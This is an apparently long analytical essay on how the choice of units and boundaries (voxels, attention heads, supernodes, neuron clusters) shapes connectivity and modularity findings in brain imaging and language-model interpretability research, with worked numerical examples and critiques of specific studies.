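Most researchers still average voxels rather than work with single ones, and they have decent reasons. A voxel's signal contains a lot of measurement noise, which averaging reduces. Suppose that two areas have exactly the same activity, and that half of the variance in every voxel is noise unrelated to the noise in other voxels. The correlation between single voxels in the two areas is then 0.5. Averaging 88 voxels in each area raises it to 0.99, much closer to the true value of 1.

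Researchers also average voxels into regions to reduce computation. An atlas of 116 regions has 6,670 possible links, while 20,000 voxels have about 200 million. Korhonen and colleagues note that researchers who use voxels as nodes have to discard most of the links to make the computation manageable, so they lose information too. According to *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification*, coarse atlases can hide important connections, but overly fine ones can add noise and create spurious connections.

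Even voxels are arbitrary units. Each is a box in the fMRI scanner's grid, and if the person's head had been a couple of millimetres to one side, every box would have held slightly different tissue. Korhonen and colleagues recorded voxels of 3.1 by 3.1 by 4 millimetres, then converted them to 4-millimetre cubes as a routine step in aligning different people's brains. They think the brain's real functional areas are probably larger than voxels, so well-defined regions could give more accurate results. They advise researchers to consider carefully whether to average over anatomical regions, and to be wary of strong correlations between inconsistent regions.

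## Where do interpretability studies group units in advance, and are their links affected?

Averaging voxels can produce a strong link between two brain regions even when their voxels are only weakly related. Interpretability researchers take a similar risk when they treat attention heads, experts or hand-made groups of features as nodes in a network. No study found so far measures how much the grouping contributes to the links between these nodes, but the published methods and controls suggest which problems are likely and which are unlikely.

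| Practice | Node | Signal | Link between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head correlations | An attention head | Length of its output at each token | Correlation over tokens |
| Head synergy | A head or an expert | Length of its output at each token | Information the pair gives about its own next values |
| Attribution graphs | A hand-made group of features | Activations on a single prompt | Signed influence on that prompt |

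### Attention heads as brain regions

Li and colleagues copy the methods of brain imaging most closely, though they don't claim that language models work like brains. They wanted to describe a whole model before choosing a task to explain, so they treated each attention head as a brain region and a run over ordinary text as a scan of a person at rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head computes 128 numbers at each token, and its output weights turn these into the 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues use the norm of this 4,096-number vector as the head's signal.

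Two heads' norms can correlate even if the heads do unrelated jobs. The effect is easiest to calculate for the squared norm of a head's 128 numbers. If the squares of all the numbers in the layer have the same variance and any two squares correlate at just 0.02, the squared norms of two random sets of 128 numbers correlate at 0.72. A correlation of 0.4 between two real heads is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for random sets, which Li and colleagues don't report.

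Their correction for the length of the residual-stream vector addresses a related problem, the input that all heads in a layer share, which they call the dominant artifact in their setting. Brain researchers still argue about the equivalent step. The formula seems to use the length at layer 0, before any layer has added to the stream. In Llama, the stream at that point holds only the fixed vector for the current token, so its length depends on the token and not on the surrounding text. If the formula does use that length, the correction can remove a shared reaction to particular tokens, but probably not a shared reaction to a change of topic, which appears only after some layers have processed the context. Strong correlations within layers remain in the corrected data, both in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M, another small model with the same number of layers and heads.

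Despite this, one result holds up well. Llama's heads correlate about twice as strongly within their sets of four as between sets (0.36 against 0.18). Li and colleagues predicted this gap before collecting any data on Llama. Both figures come from pairs in the same layer, so a component that affects the whole layer equally would raise both figures and couldn't explain the gap. When Li and colleagues randomly reassigned heads to sets 10,000 times, the gap averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0034.

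It is less clear what the four heads have in common. They share the weights for keys, which determine which earlier tokens a head can pick out, and for values, which determine what it copies from them. Because all four copy from the same value vectors, their outputs will all tend to be long when they attend to tokens where those vectors are long, whatever each head does with the information. Li and colleagues point out that each head has its own queries and output weights, so the outputs could have diverged. The link within a set is real, but it may reflect shared weights more than similar functions.

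### Do the correlations recover a known circuit?

A harder test is whether the correlations reflect what heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with the right name. The circuit it describes contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes by role. Li and colleagues recorded all 144 heads over 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and used the correlations to sort them into communities, so these groups came from the data. They then checked whether the communities matched the seven classes.

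They scored the match with normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 × I(C; Y) / (H(C) + H(Y))

C is a head's community and Y is its class. As in the aggregability index, H is uncertainty and I is how much knowing either C or Y reduces uncertainty about the other. The score is 0 if communities and classes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.41 with the raw correlations and 0.37 with the corrected ones. A network of the same shape with random weights scored 0.05.

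The comparison with 0.05 makes the result look stronger than it is. When Li and colleagues kept the communities and shuffled the class labels among the 26 heads, the score averaged about 0.17, because some agreement arises by chance with so few heads and so many classes. The real scores are still well above that, and only about 3 shuffles in 10,000 would reach 0.41.

They also report purity, the share of the 26 heads that are in the community containing most of their class. It was 0.85 with the raw correlations and 0.81 with the corrected ones, compared with 0.70 for random weights and about 0.66 for shuffled labels. High purity is easy to get, since putting every head in one community would give 1.

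A bigger worry is that communities could match the classes fairly well just by following depth. Heads in the same layer correlate strongly, and the classes sit at different depths because the circuit passes information from layer to layer. Grouping the 26 heads by their published layer positions, without any activity data, matches the classes at least as well as the communities do. Splitting GPT-2's 12 layers into a lower and an upper half gives an NMI of 0.43 and a purity of 0.96, and splitting them into four bands of three gives an NMI of 0.66.

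The communities could still contain information that depth doesn't. Shuffling labels only among heads from nearby layers would test this. Li and colleagues ran a similar control on Llama, shuffling heads within layers. The Llama communities kept the sets of four together with a purity of 0.795, compared with 0.685 for the shuffled sets. Depth can't explain this modest difference.

### A correlation near zero that hides positive ones

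Li and colleagues also measured how strongly heads are connected, using only the model's weights. The structural connectivity between an earlier head A and a later head B is large if the directions A writes to line up with the directions B reads from. This measure is a sum over three routes, through B's queries, keys and values. Li and colleagues then tested whether strongly connected pairs also have strongly correlated activity, by correlating the two measures over all pairs in which A's layer comes before B's.

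In GPT-2, the value for all pairs was −0.03, which suggests that wiring and activity are unrelated, but it was 0.20 within each of the middle and last thirds of the layers. In Pythia-160M, the overall value was zero, with 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. In Llama, the overall value was 0.075, and it fell from 0.173 in the early layers to 0.104 in the middle and 0.011 in the late ones.

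Averaging didn't cause this, because nobody merged any heads. The overall figure pools pairs of heads from different depths, so Robinson's formula for individuals and areas applies, with pairs in place of individuals and bands of layers in place of states. Suppose there are two bands, wiring and activity correlate at 0.20 within each, and 19% of the variance in each measure lies between the bands. If the band with stronger wiring has weaker correlations in activity, the overall correlation is −0.19 + 0.81 × 0.20, or about −0.03.

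GPT-2 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If each third includes only pairs with both heads inside it, the three thirds cover 2,592 of these pairs. The other 73% connect heads in different thirds and affect only the overall figure.

Li and colleagues conclude that the breakdown by depth is more informative than the single number, which seems right. But the breakdown also has boundaries, and they report only thirds. Quarters, or groups based on the distance between the two heads, might give different values.

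### Synergy between heads and experts

A correlation between two heads doesn't show whether they duplicate each other's information or combine different information. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tried to separate redundancy, which is information that either of two sources gives by itself, from synergy, which is information that they give only together. With two coin tosses, for example, one result reveals nothing about whether the coins match, but both results together show whether they do.

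They gave several models prompts ranging from grammar corrections to creative writing, and recorded the norm of every head's output at each token of a 100-token answer, or of experts' outputs for DeepSeek V2 Lite. They measured each head's norm before applying its output weights, whereas Li and colleagues measured it afterwards. Output weights can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the same head can have different signals in two studies that both use "the norm of its output".

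For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two heads' current norms carry about their next norms, and how much of that information stays redundant or stays synergistic from one token to the next. They averaged each head's results over all its partners, ranked the heads on synergy and on redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. They then averaged these differences within each layer.

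The middle layers came out as mostly synergistic and the early and late layers as mostly redundant. This held for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and for DeepSeek's experts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare it to a similar pattern in the human brain.

If activations throughout a model slowly grow and shrink during an answer, each head's norm helps to predict every other head's next norm, so the pairs look redundant rather than synergistic. But this shared variation could be stronger in the early and late layers, which would make the middle layers look synergistic by comparison. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe any correction for the norm of the residual stream.

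Two heads that have nothing to do with each other can also score as synergistic. Researchers disagree about how to calculate redundancy. According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, the synergistic-core study used the smaller of the two amounts of information that the heads give separately. They warn that this rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. (Rosas is a co-author of both papers, so this isn't an outside critique.)

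Suppose heads A and B are independent, and each one's norm gives 0.3 bits of information about its own next value and none about the other's. Together they give 0.6 bits about the pair's next values. The rule sets redundancy at 0.3 bits. That covers all the information either head gives alone, so the remaining 0.3 bits count as synergy, even though the heads are independent. The study's measure also tracks each kind of information from one token to the next, and by the same rule this pair has 0.6 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy.

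The formula printed in the original paper differs slightly, because it takes the smaller amount separately for each possible outcome, but it would usually give independent heads some synergy too. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its norm is steady over time and unrelated to the norms of other heads. High synergy in the middle layers would then suggest that their heads duplicate each other less, but not that they integrate information.

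### Do the synergistic heads matter more?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened on the models, which supports their claims better than correlations alone. Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the model's predictions more than switching them off in random order. They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic heads and least when they disturbed the most redundant ones.

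They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the more synergistic half outperformed updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs of each, and outperformed updating the more redundant half by about 5 standard deviations. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

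These experiments are good evidence that the chosen heads matter, but weaker evidence that synergy is the reason. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole model and the most redundant heads are mostly near its two ends. The same results could therefore occur if middle layers matter more for mathematics and respond better to reinforcement learning, regardless of their heads' synergy. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads from the same layer would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

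Riedl and Rosas also note that the method only considers pairs, so it misses information available only from three or more heads together, and that a full analysis becomes unmanageable at around six sources. They warn that differences in how variable the signals are can be mistaken for differences in synergy, and that errors accumulate because synergy is what remains after subtracting several large estimates.

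They note that a "part" of a language model could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer, and that claims about synergy hold only for the parts the researcher chose. They ask researchers to report results for at least one other choice of parts. Their example is the synergistic core, which appears for both heads and experts, but the head and expert results come from different models. A test of the scale effect would analyse the same model both ways, or merge its heads into larger groups and check whether the core stays in the middle.

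This question could matter more if studies follow Riedl and Rosas's suggestion to group heads into "a handful of functional modules" to make a full analysis feasible. Each module would then need its own signal, and averaging or summing norms would again amplify shared components.

### Features merged by hand

Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph for a single prompt, and its edges measure influence rather than correlation. An edge equals the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the paths that lead from it to the target. An edge of −2, for example, means the source lowers the target's input by 2 on that prompt. Features that are active together but have no path between them get no edge, so a nuisance factor that only makes them rise and fall together can't link them.

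When they merge features into supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues compute the influence of supernode S on supernode T as

edge(S → T) = Σₜ fₜ (Σₛ Aₛₜ) / Σₜ fₜ

where Aₛₜ is the influence of feature s in S on feature t in T. The weight fₜ appears to be the share of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula adds up the influences of the source features and averages them over the target features. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't divide by a spread that averaging has shrunk, so a faint shared component can't grow into a strong link.

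The result still depends on the boundaries. If six source features each add 0.1 to a target, a single supernode containing all six has an edge of 0.6, while two supernodes of three features have edges of 0.3 each. In the acronym example, the supernode that promotes an initial D contains six features and the one that promotes an A contains one. Reversing the sign of the A feature barely changed the model's answer, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute partly to the supernode's small size. They saw an effect when they made the intervention five times as strong. The grouping could therefore mislead a reader into concluding from the first result that the A step is unimportant.

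Positive and negative influences can also cancel. Ameisen and colleagues try to prevent this by preferring supernodes whose features affect later nodes in the same direction.

Merging can even create a path that the unmerged graph doesn't have. Suppose feature A excites B1, and B2 excites C. Nothing connects B1 to B2, so A has no effect on C. If a researcher merges B1 and B2 into B because both concern basketball, the simplified graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C. Both arrows are accurate, but together they wrongly imply that A affects C. Drawing that conclusion is the closest thing to an ecological fallacy in these graphs, because it infers a relation between features from relations between groups.

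An intervention can expose such a path. If someone suppresses A, the total activation of B falls because B1 weakens, but C stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues run experiments of this kind. They say the experiments really test the indirect effects, since their method of intervening nearly guarantees the direct ones.

In one case, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the final digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the first path and left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. That fits the graph, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 predicted by the same logic.

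Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. They usually change a whole supernode at once, check only the direction of the effects, and use whichever layers give the largest effect. Their evidence for single features is firmer. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They report no such correlation for supernodes, and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

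The groups may include features that don't belong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on text examples. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so supernodes for vaguer ideas probably contain more misplaced features.

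Ameisen and colleagues do use joint activity when they look for links that hold across many prompts. Many weights connect features that are never active together. To filter these out, they multiply the weight from feature i to feature j by E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], where a is a feature's activation and E is the average over many tokens. This ratio is the average activation of i, with each token counted in proportion to j's activation. They found that this turned some extremely small weights into strong links. The links are between single features, so grouping didn't cause this change, but sums of these links over supernodes would also depend on joint activity.

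### Automating the groups

Making supernodes by hand is slow, and several teams have tried to automate it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron by the input words that activate it and the output words it promotes or suppresses, then clusters neurons with similar descriptions. These modules are based on the data rather than set in advance, but the paper is useful here because it measures cancellation.

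Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that respond to the same input but push the output in opposite directions. Grouping such neurons in one cluster weakens any intervention on that cluster. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues counted how many pairs of neurons within each cluster had opposite effects on every output word they examined.

| Clustering method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters |
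|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Their method without normalisation | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| K-means | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Ward | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on combined descriptions | 20.2% | 22.5% |

Ordinary clustering therefore puts many opposing neurons together, and their own method almost eliminates such pairs. But two neurons that oppose each other on four output words and agree on a fifth aren't counted as opposing, so some cancellation may remain even at 0.0%.

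The clusters are also not very distinct. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close a cluster's members are to each other with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. The method Arora and colleagues chose scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. Many neurons could apparently have gone into a neighbouring cluster almost as easily, which makes a zoning effect more likely. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand and average the members' profiles before describing each cluster in words, so the description can miss differences between members.

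*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules to group features by their responses to a few test prompts about the relevant concepts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini sorts the features of Gemma-2-2B by their written descriptions.

That paper includes a random grouping, which is rare in this literature. The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a supernode and ten features, and asked which feature belonged to the supernode. The model picked the right one 22.1% of the time for random groups, 66.6% for human-made groups, and between 80.8% and 93.4% for automated groups, depending on the settings. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

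The automated groups have an advantage in this test because GPT-5 mini made them by comparing feature descriptions, which the test also compares. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as similar edges. In a second test, the model had to recognise texts that activate a supernode's features. The human and automated groups scored nearly the same, at 81.8% and between 81.7% and 84.2% respectively. Random groups scored 54.7%, and guessing would give 50%.

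Both tests show that the groups are much easier to describe than random ones. Neither test uses the edges between groups, so they don't show whether those edges would differ from the edges between random groups. The grouping method also ignores the edges, along with each feature's layer and position in the prompt. The average group had about 4 features when GPT-5 mini was given only the 50 most influential ones, and about 26 when it was given the whole graph. Because the edge formula sums over source features, an edge could change a lot between these settings.

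The best evidence for the automated groups comes from 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In 97 of them, the method found a supernode for the intermediate place (here, Texas). Switching that supernode off made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made that answer more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

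### What random weights and ablations can rule out

A network with random weights has the same layers, residual stream and heads as the trained one, so if a pattern appears in both, the architecture is enough to produce it. Li and colleagues use this comparison to rule out architecture alone as the reason GPT-2's communities match the circuit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar argument using copies of Pythia-1B saved during training, in which the synergistic core is missing at the start and forms gradually.

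But training can also produce nuisance components. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including the GPT-2 and Pythia families. One proposed explanation is that later layers write larger outputs to drown out old information. If models learn to do this, a component related to overall size could appear in a trained network but not in a random one. It would then pass the random-weight control without linking any two heads in particular. Depth could also produce such a component in the GPT-2 result, since training may be what makes heads in different layers behave differently.

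Shuffling labels tests only whether the correlations line up with known classes or sets. It leaves every correlation unchanged, so the result would be the same if grouping had inflated them all equally. Li and colleagues also describe a control that scrambles each head's signal over time. A correlation that exceeds this control isn't due to chance, but it could still come from a nuisance factor the heads share, because scrambling removes that factor's effect too.

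Ablation shows that a module affects the model's output, but not that two modules are linked, since both can affect the output without affecting each other. To test a link, a researcher has to change one module and measure the other, as Ameisen and colleagues do with supernodes. Even then, a change in the second module's total activation may come from one or two of its features, which a researcher can check only by measuring the features individually.

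## Do findings about modular organisation change with the units and boundaries chosen?

A misplaced feature can distort one link between two modules, but the choice of units can affect whether researchers conclude that a language model has specialised parts at all. Researchers disagree about whether these parts exist, and they have also divided up their models in different ways.

### Blocks, neurons and subspaces

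Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied blocks of weights predefined by the architecture in three versions of Llama 2. They linked cognitive skills to the multiple-choice datasets that require them, and linked each dataset to the blocks that matter for it, as estimated by pruning (removing weights). From these links they built one network of skills and another of blocks, and searched both for communities.

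The communities of skills didn't match standard cognitive functions such as memory, executive function and social cognition, however heavily the researchers pruned the model. Each community of blocks had a distinct mix of skills, but fine-tuning only the blocks relevant to certain skills was not clearly better than fine-tuning a random set of the same size. Fine-tuning every block gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models spread skills more widely than the human brain does.

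The design links skills to blocks only through datasets, so two skills that the same datasets require will look alike even if the model handles them in different places.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using single neurons. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For every MLP neuron, they computed

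attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

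Two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons if they belonged to the same domain and 6% if they didn't (average Jaccard indices of 12.9% and 3.0%). Han and colleagues then disrupted one task's top neurons while a model performed another task, by giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The difference was weakest for social reasoning, where it was not statistically significant (7.9 points against 2.0).

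In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared several kinds of unit within the same networks. They counted two functions as separable if disabling one set of units harms only the first function and disabling another set harms only the second. They looked for such sets among the original units, then among units produced by rotating the activation space, and then among units produced by any invertible linear transformation. Each new unit is a weighted mixture of the original ones, and a set of new units spans a subspace.

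Their clearest results come from small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. They disabled each set in turn and computed

separation = smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss

counting negative values as zero. The table shows the scores for two networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. The two functions were responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks differ in the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input.

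| Curve | Original units | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh network looks fairly modular when we examine its subspaces but not at all modular when we examine its units. Even searching for the best assignment of the original units raised the score only to 0.08.

A flexible transformation has an advantage because it includes the stricter ones as special cases. Saha and colleagues tested whether flexibility alone could explain the result, using ten recurrent networks trained on a different task. The learned transformations scored 0.26 on average, while random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and transformations trained on shuffled labels scored 0.01. The method also doesn't find modules everywhere, since it failed to separate pairs of tasks that share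 much of their computation, which scored about 0.05 at most.

Their evidence from language models is weaker because it involves no ablation. They split each sentence's vector into a part for syntax and a part for meaning, then used each part to look up sentences with the same grammatical structure. When the parts were sets of original units, the meaning part found the right sentence about 67% as often as the syntax part did, so the separation was weak. That figure fell to 15% after a rotation and to 6% with an invertible map.

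### Does the choice of units explain the disagreement?

The choice of units probably explains some of the variation in findings about modular organisation. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning sit in the same middle-to-late layers but are mostly different neurons. An analyst who used whole layers as units would see all three kinds of reasoning depend on the same layers, and could easily conclude that the model doesn't separate them. Blocks of weights could also hide the separation, because a block that contains both arithmetic neurons and social-reasoning neurons matters for both arithmetic and social reasoning.

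But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. One starts from labels for the skills a dataset calls for and estimates importance by pruning. The other starts from pairs of prompts that isolate a single difference and estimates importance from gradients. They also use different models, which could matter a lot. When Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, they found only a division between language and everything else. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) links modularity to the granularity of the training data, which would make some models more modular than others whatever units an analyst picks.

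A cleaner test would add up the attribution scores within each block, using the same models and tasks, and check how much of the fourfold difference in overlap remains. Until someone runs that test, the comparison in recurrent networks is better evidence of a unit effect, because it uses the same network, tasks and measure throughout.

The functions also have boundaries. Saha and colleagues try to separate syntax from word meaning, but both fall within the single language domain used by Han and colleagues. A model's neurons could therefore separate language from arithmetic without separating syntax from word meaning, and both papers would be right. Han and colleagues have some evidence for their four domains. When they clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the clusters matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, although they had set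 the algorithm to produce four clusters. They also say that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

Their choice of the top 0.1% is another boundary, and they tested it. The accuracy figures in this table come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within a domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
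|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The difference is statistically significant in every row, so there is some modularity at every cutoff, but its size varies. With the top 0.05%, tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, and with the top 5% only 1.4 times as much. Han and colleagues point out that large sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, but this explains little of the drop, because two random sets of 5% would have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%, far below the observed 10.2%. The wider sets seem to include many neurons that help with tasks of all kinds. A study that started with the 5% cutoff might have emphasised how much the domains share.

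### A neuron is a choice of axis

Geographers can always analyse individuals instead of areas, because moving the boundaries doesn't change the people. Neurons are a less secure basic unit than people. If a layer has two neurons, its activation at each token is a point on a plane whose axes are the neurons. Rotating the axes produces two new units that describe the same points equally well.

Rotating the axes can change the correlation between units without adding or losing information. Suppose neurons x and y are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the units u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Both have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

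McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the vector for CA is (3, 1), which a person can read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the space makes the numbers unreadable, but the pairs still form a regular pattern, and later parts of a network can easily undo the change. A network may therefore be able to use structure that nobody can see in its neurons.

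A single entry of the residual-stream vector is a much more arbitrary unit than an MLP neuron. An MLP applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons just before that step would change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues explained that rotating the stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's output unchanged.

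Papers use the word "neuron" both for MLP neurons in the usual sense and for entries of a representation vector. Han and colleagues study MLP neurons. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, use the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. The language-model experiments of Saha and colleagues also use entries of a layer's representation, so their weak separation between single units isn't strong evidence about MLP neurons. Still, applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately doesn't guarantee that functions will line up with units. Both recurrent networks did this, but functions lined up with units only in the softplus network.

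Sparse autoencoder features don't settle which units to use either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) discusses groups of features that vary together and jointly form one geometric object. It compares them to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in one small area and that together encode its location. If a concept is represented this way, a single feature covers only part of it.

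No level is plainly the bottom one, and an analyst who finds no specialised neurons and concludes that a network has no modules is making something like the individualistic fallacy. The choice of axis also affects some module signals more than others. Rotating the units inside a module leaves the length of the module's vector unchanged but generally changes its mean, because the mean measures activity along the direction in which all the units rise equally. Studies that use norms avoid this problem but still depend on which units are in the module.

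### Modules drawn from data

An analyst can derive module boundaries from the activations instead of taking them from the architecture. This should make modules more consistent and put fewer units in the wrong module. Links between modules should then depend less on the amplification of a faint shared component. The gain can be small, however. Regions in the connectivity-based Brainnetome atlas were only slightly more consistent than those in anatomical atlases.

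In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the starting point is a table of how strongly each neuron of a Qwen2.5 model responds to each of many text samples. An algorithm sorts both the neurons and the samples into K groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of samples. It moves one neuron or sample at a time, looking for the largest value of

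score = (average activation inside the paired groups) × (balance of group sizes)

until no move improves the score. Every neuron ends up in exactly one module. To name a module, Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the samples that activate it most.

Yu and colleagues grouped the neurons of the 3-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 and 20 modules and compared the results. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared each time. With 10 modules there was one for writing in general, and with 20 there were separate ones for creative, formal and professional writing. Likewise, a module for algorithmic programming was replaced by narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. They interpret this as a hierarchy in the model.

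That may be right, but similar names don't show that the three writing modules contain the neurons of the original one, because the score doesn't require a finer grouping to fit inside a coarser one. One could check this with the aggregability index that Gandica and colleagues devised for merged networks, which would be 1 if each of the 20 modules fell entirely inside one of the 10.

Liu and colleagues use independent component analysis, a method that brain researchers apply to fMRI scans. It treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a few hidden sources and estimates those sources by making them as independent of one another as possible. Each source has a weight for every unit, and the units with large weights form a functional network. Unlike the writing and programming modules, these networks can share units.

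Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. When they divided the features into two groups, which they called lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they divided them into three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They found the code and mathematics lobe with all five measures of joint activity they tried, although the maps differed in other respects.

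All of these methods group units that respond to the same inputs. Grouping units that have the same effects could give quite different modules. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tried both approaches on small fully connected networks. Different measures of how units respond to inputs gave mostly similar modules, and so did different measures of how units affect outputs. But the modules based on inputs had little in common with those based on outputs. Modules drawn from activations may therefore not be the parts a researcher would want to ablate.

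### Somebody still chooses the number

Deriving boundaries from data doesn't remove the scale effect, because the analyst usually has to choose the number of modules. The score that Yu and colleagues maximise can't be used to make this choice, because it favours fewer modules almost automatically. Its balance term is the harmonic mean, across modules, of the number of neurons times the number of samples. With N neurons and M samples each split into K equal groups, this is NM/K², so going from 5 modules to 20 divides it by 16 in any model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the term fell by a factor of 16.3, while average activation inside the modules only a little more than doubled.

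The choice of ten components may have affected Liu and colleagues' results. They extracted ten template networks from one set of texts, then looked for similar networks in individual samples from outside that set. They counted two networks as similar if their Jaccard index was above 0.2, which for networks of equal size means sharing more than a third of their members. Across four kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components of a short text aren't enough to recover them. Alternatively, the networks in the larger models may be unstable. Repeating the analysis with more components and longer texts would help to distinguish these explanations.

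Later work on features uses far more groups than the two or three lobes. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, divided the features of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, into 270 parcels. They tried from 10 to 300 parcels and chose the number with the best combined score for the quality of the clusters and their written descriptions and for how little the parcels duplicate each other. This is more principled than picking a round number, but weighting the three parts of the score differently could have led to a different number of parcels.

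*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses an algorithm to determine the number of clusters, and it found 814 clusters of features that are active on the same samples. But the researchers chose to link only the top 1% of feature pairs and to drop clusters with fewer than four features, and changing either setting would probably change the count. Gemma-2-2B can be accurately described as two lobes or as 270 parcels, but an analyst who correlates lobes will get a very different network from one who correlates parcels.

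### Using the same data twice

Drawing modules from the data also risks circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Suppose a researcher records 1,001 neurons that produce only unrelated noise over 100 independent tokens. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The researcher picks one neuron and makes a module from the ten others that correlate with it most. Those ten correlate with it at about 0.27 on average, but the module's mean correlates with it at about 0.66, because averaging removes most of what the ten don't share with it. On fresh tokens, the expected value of both correlations is zero.

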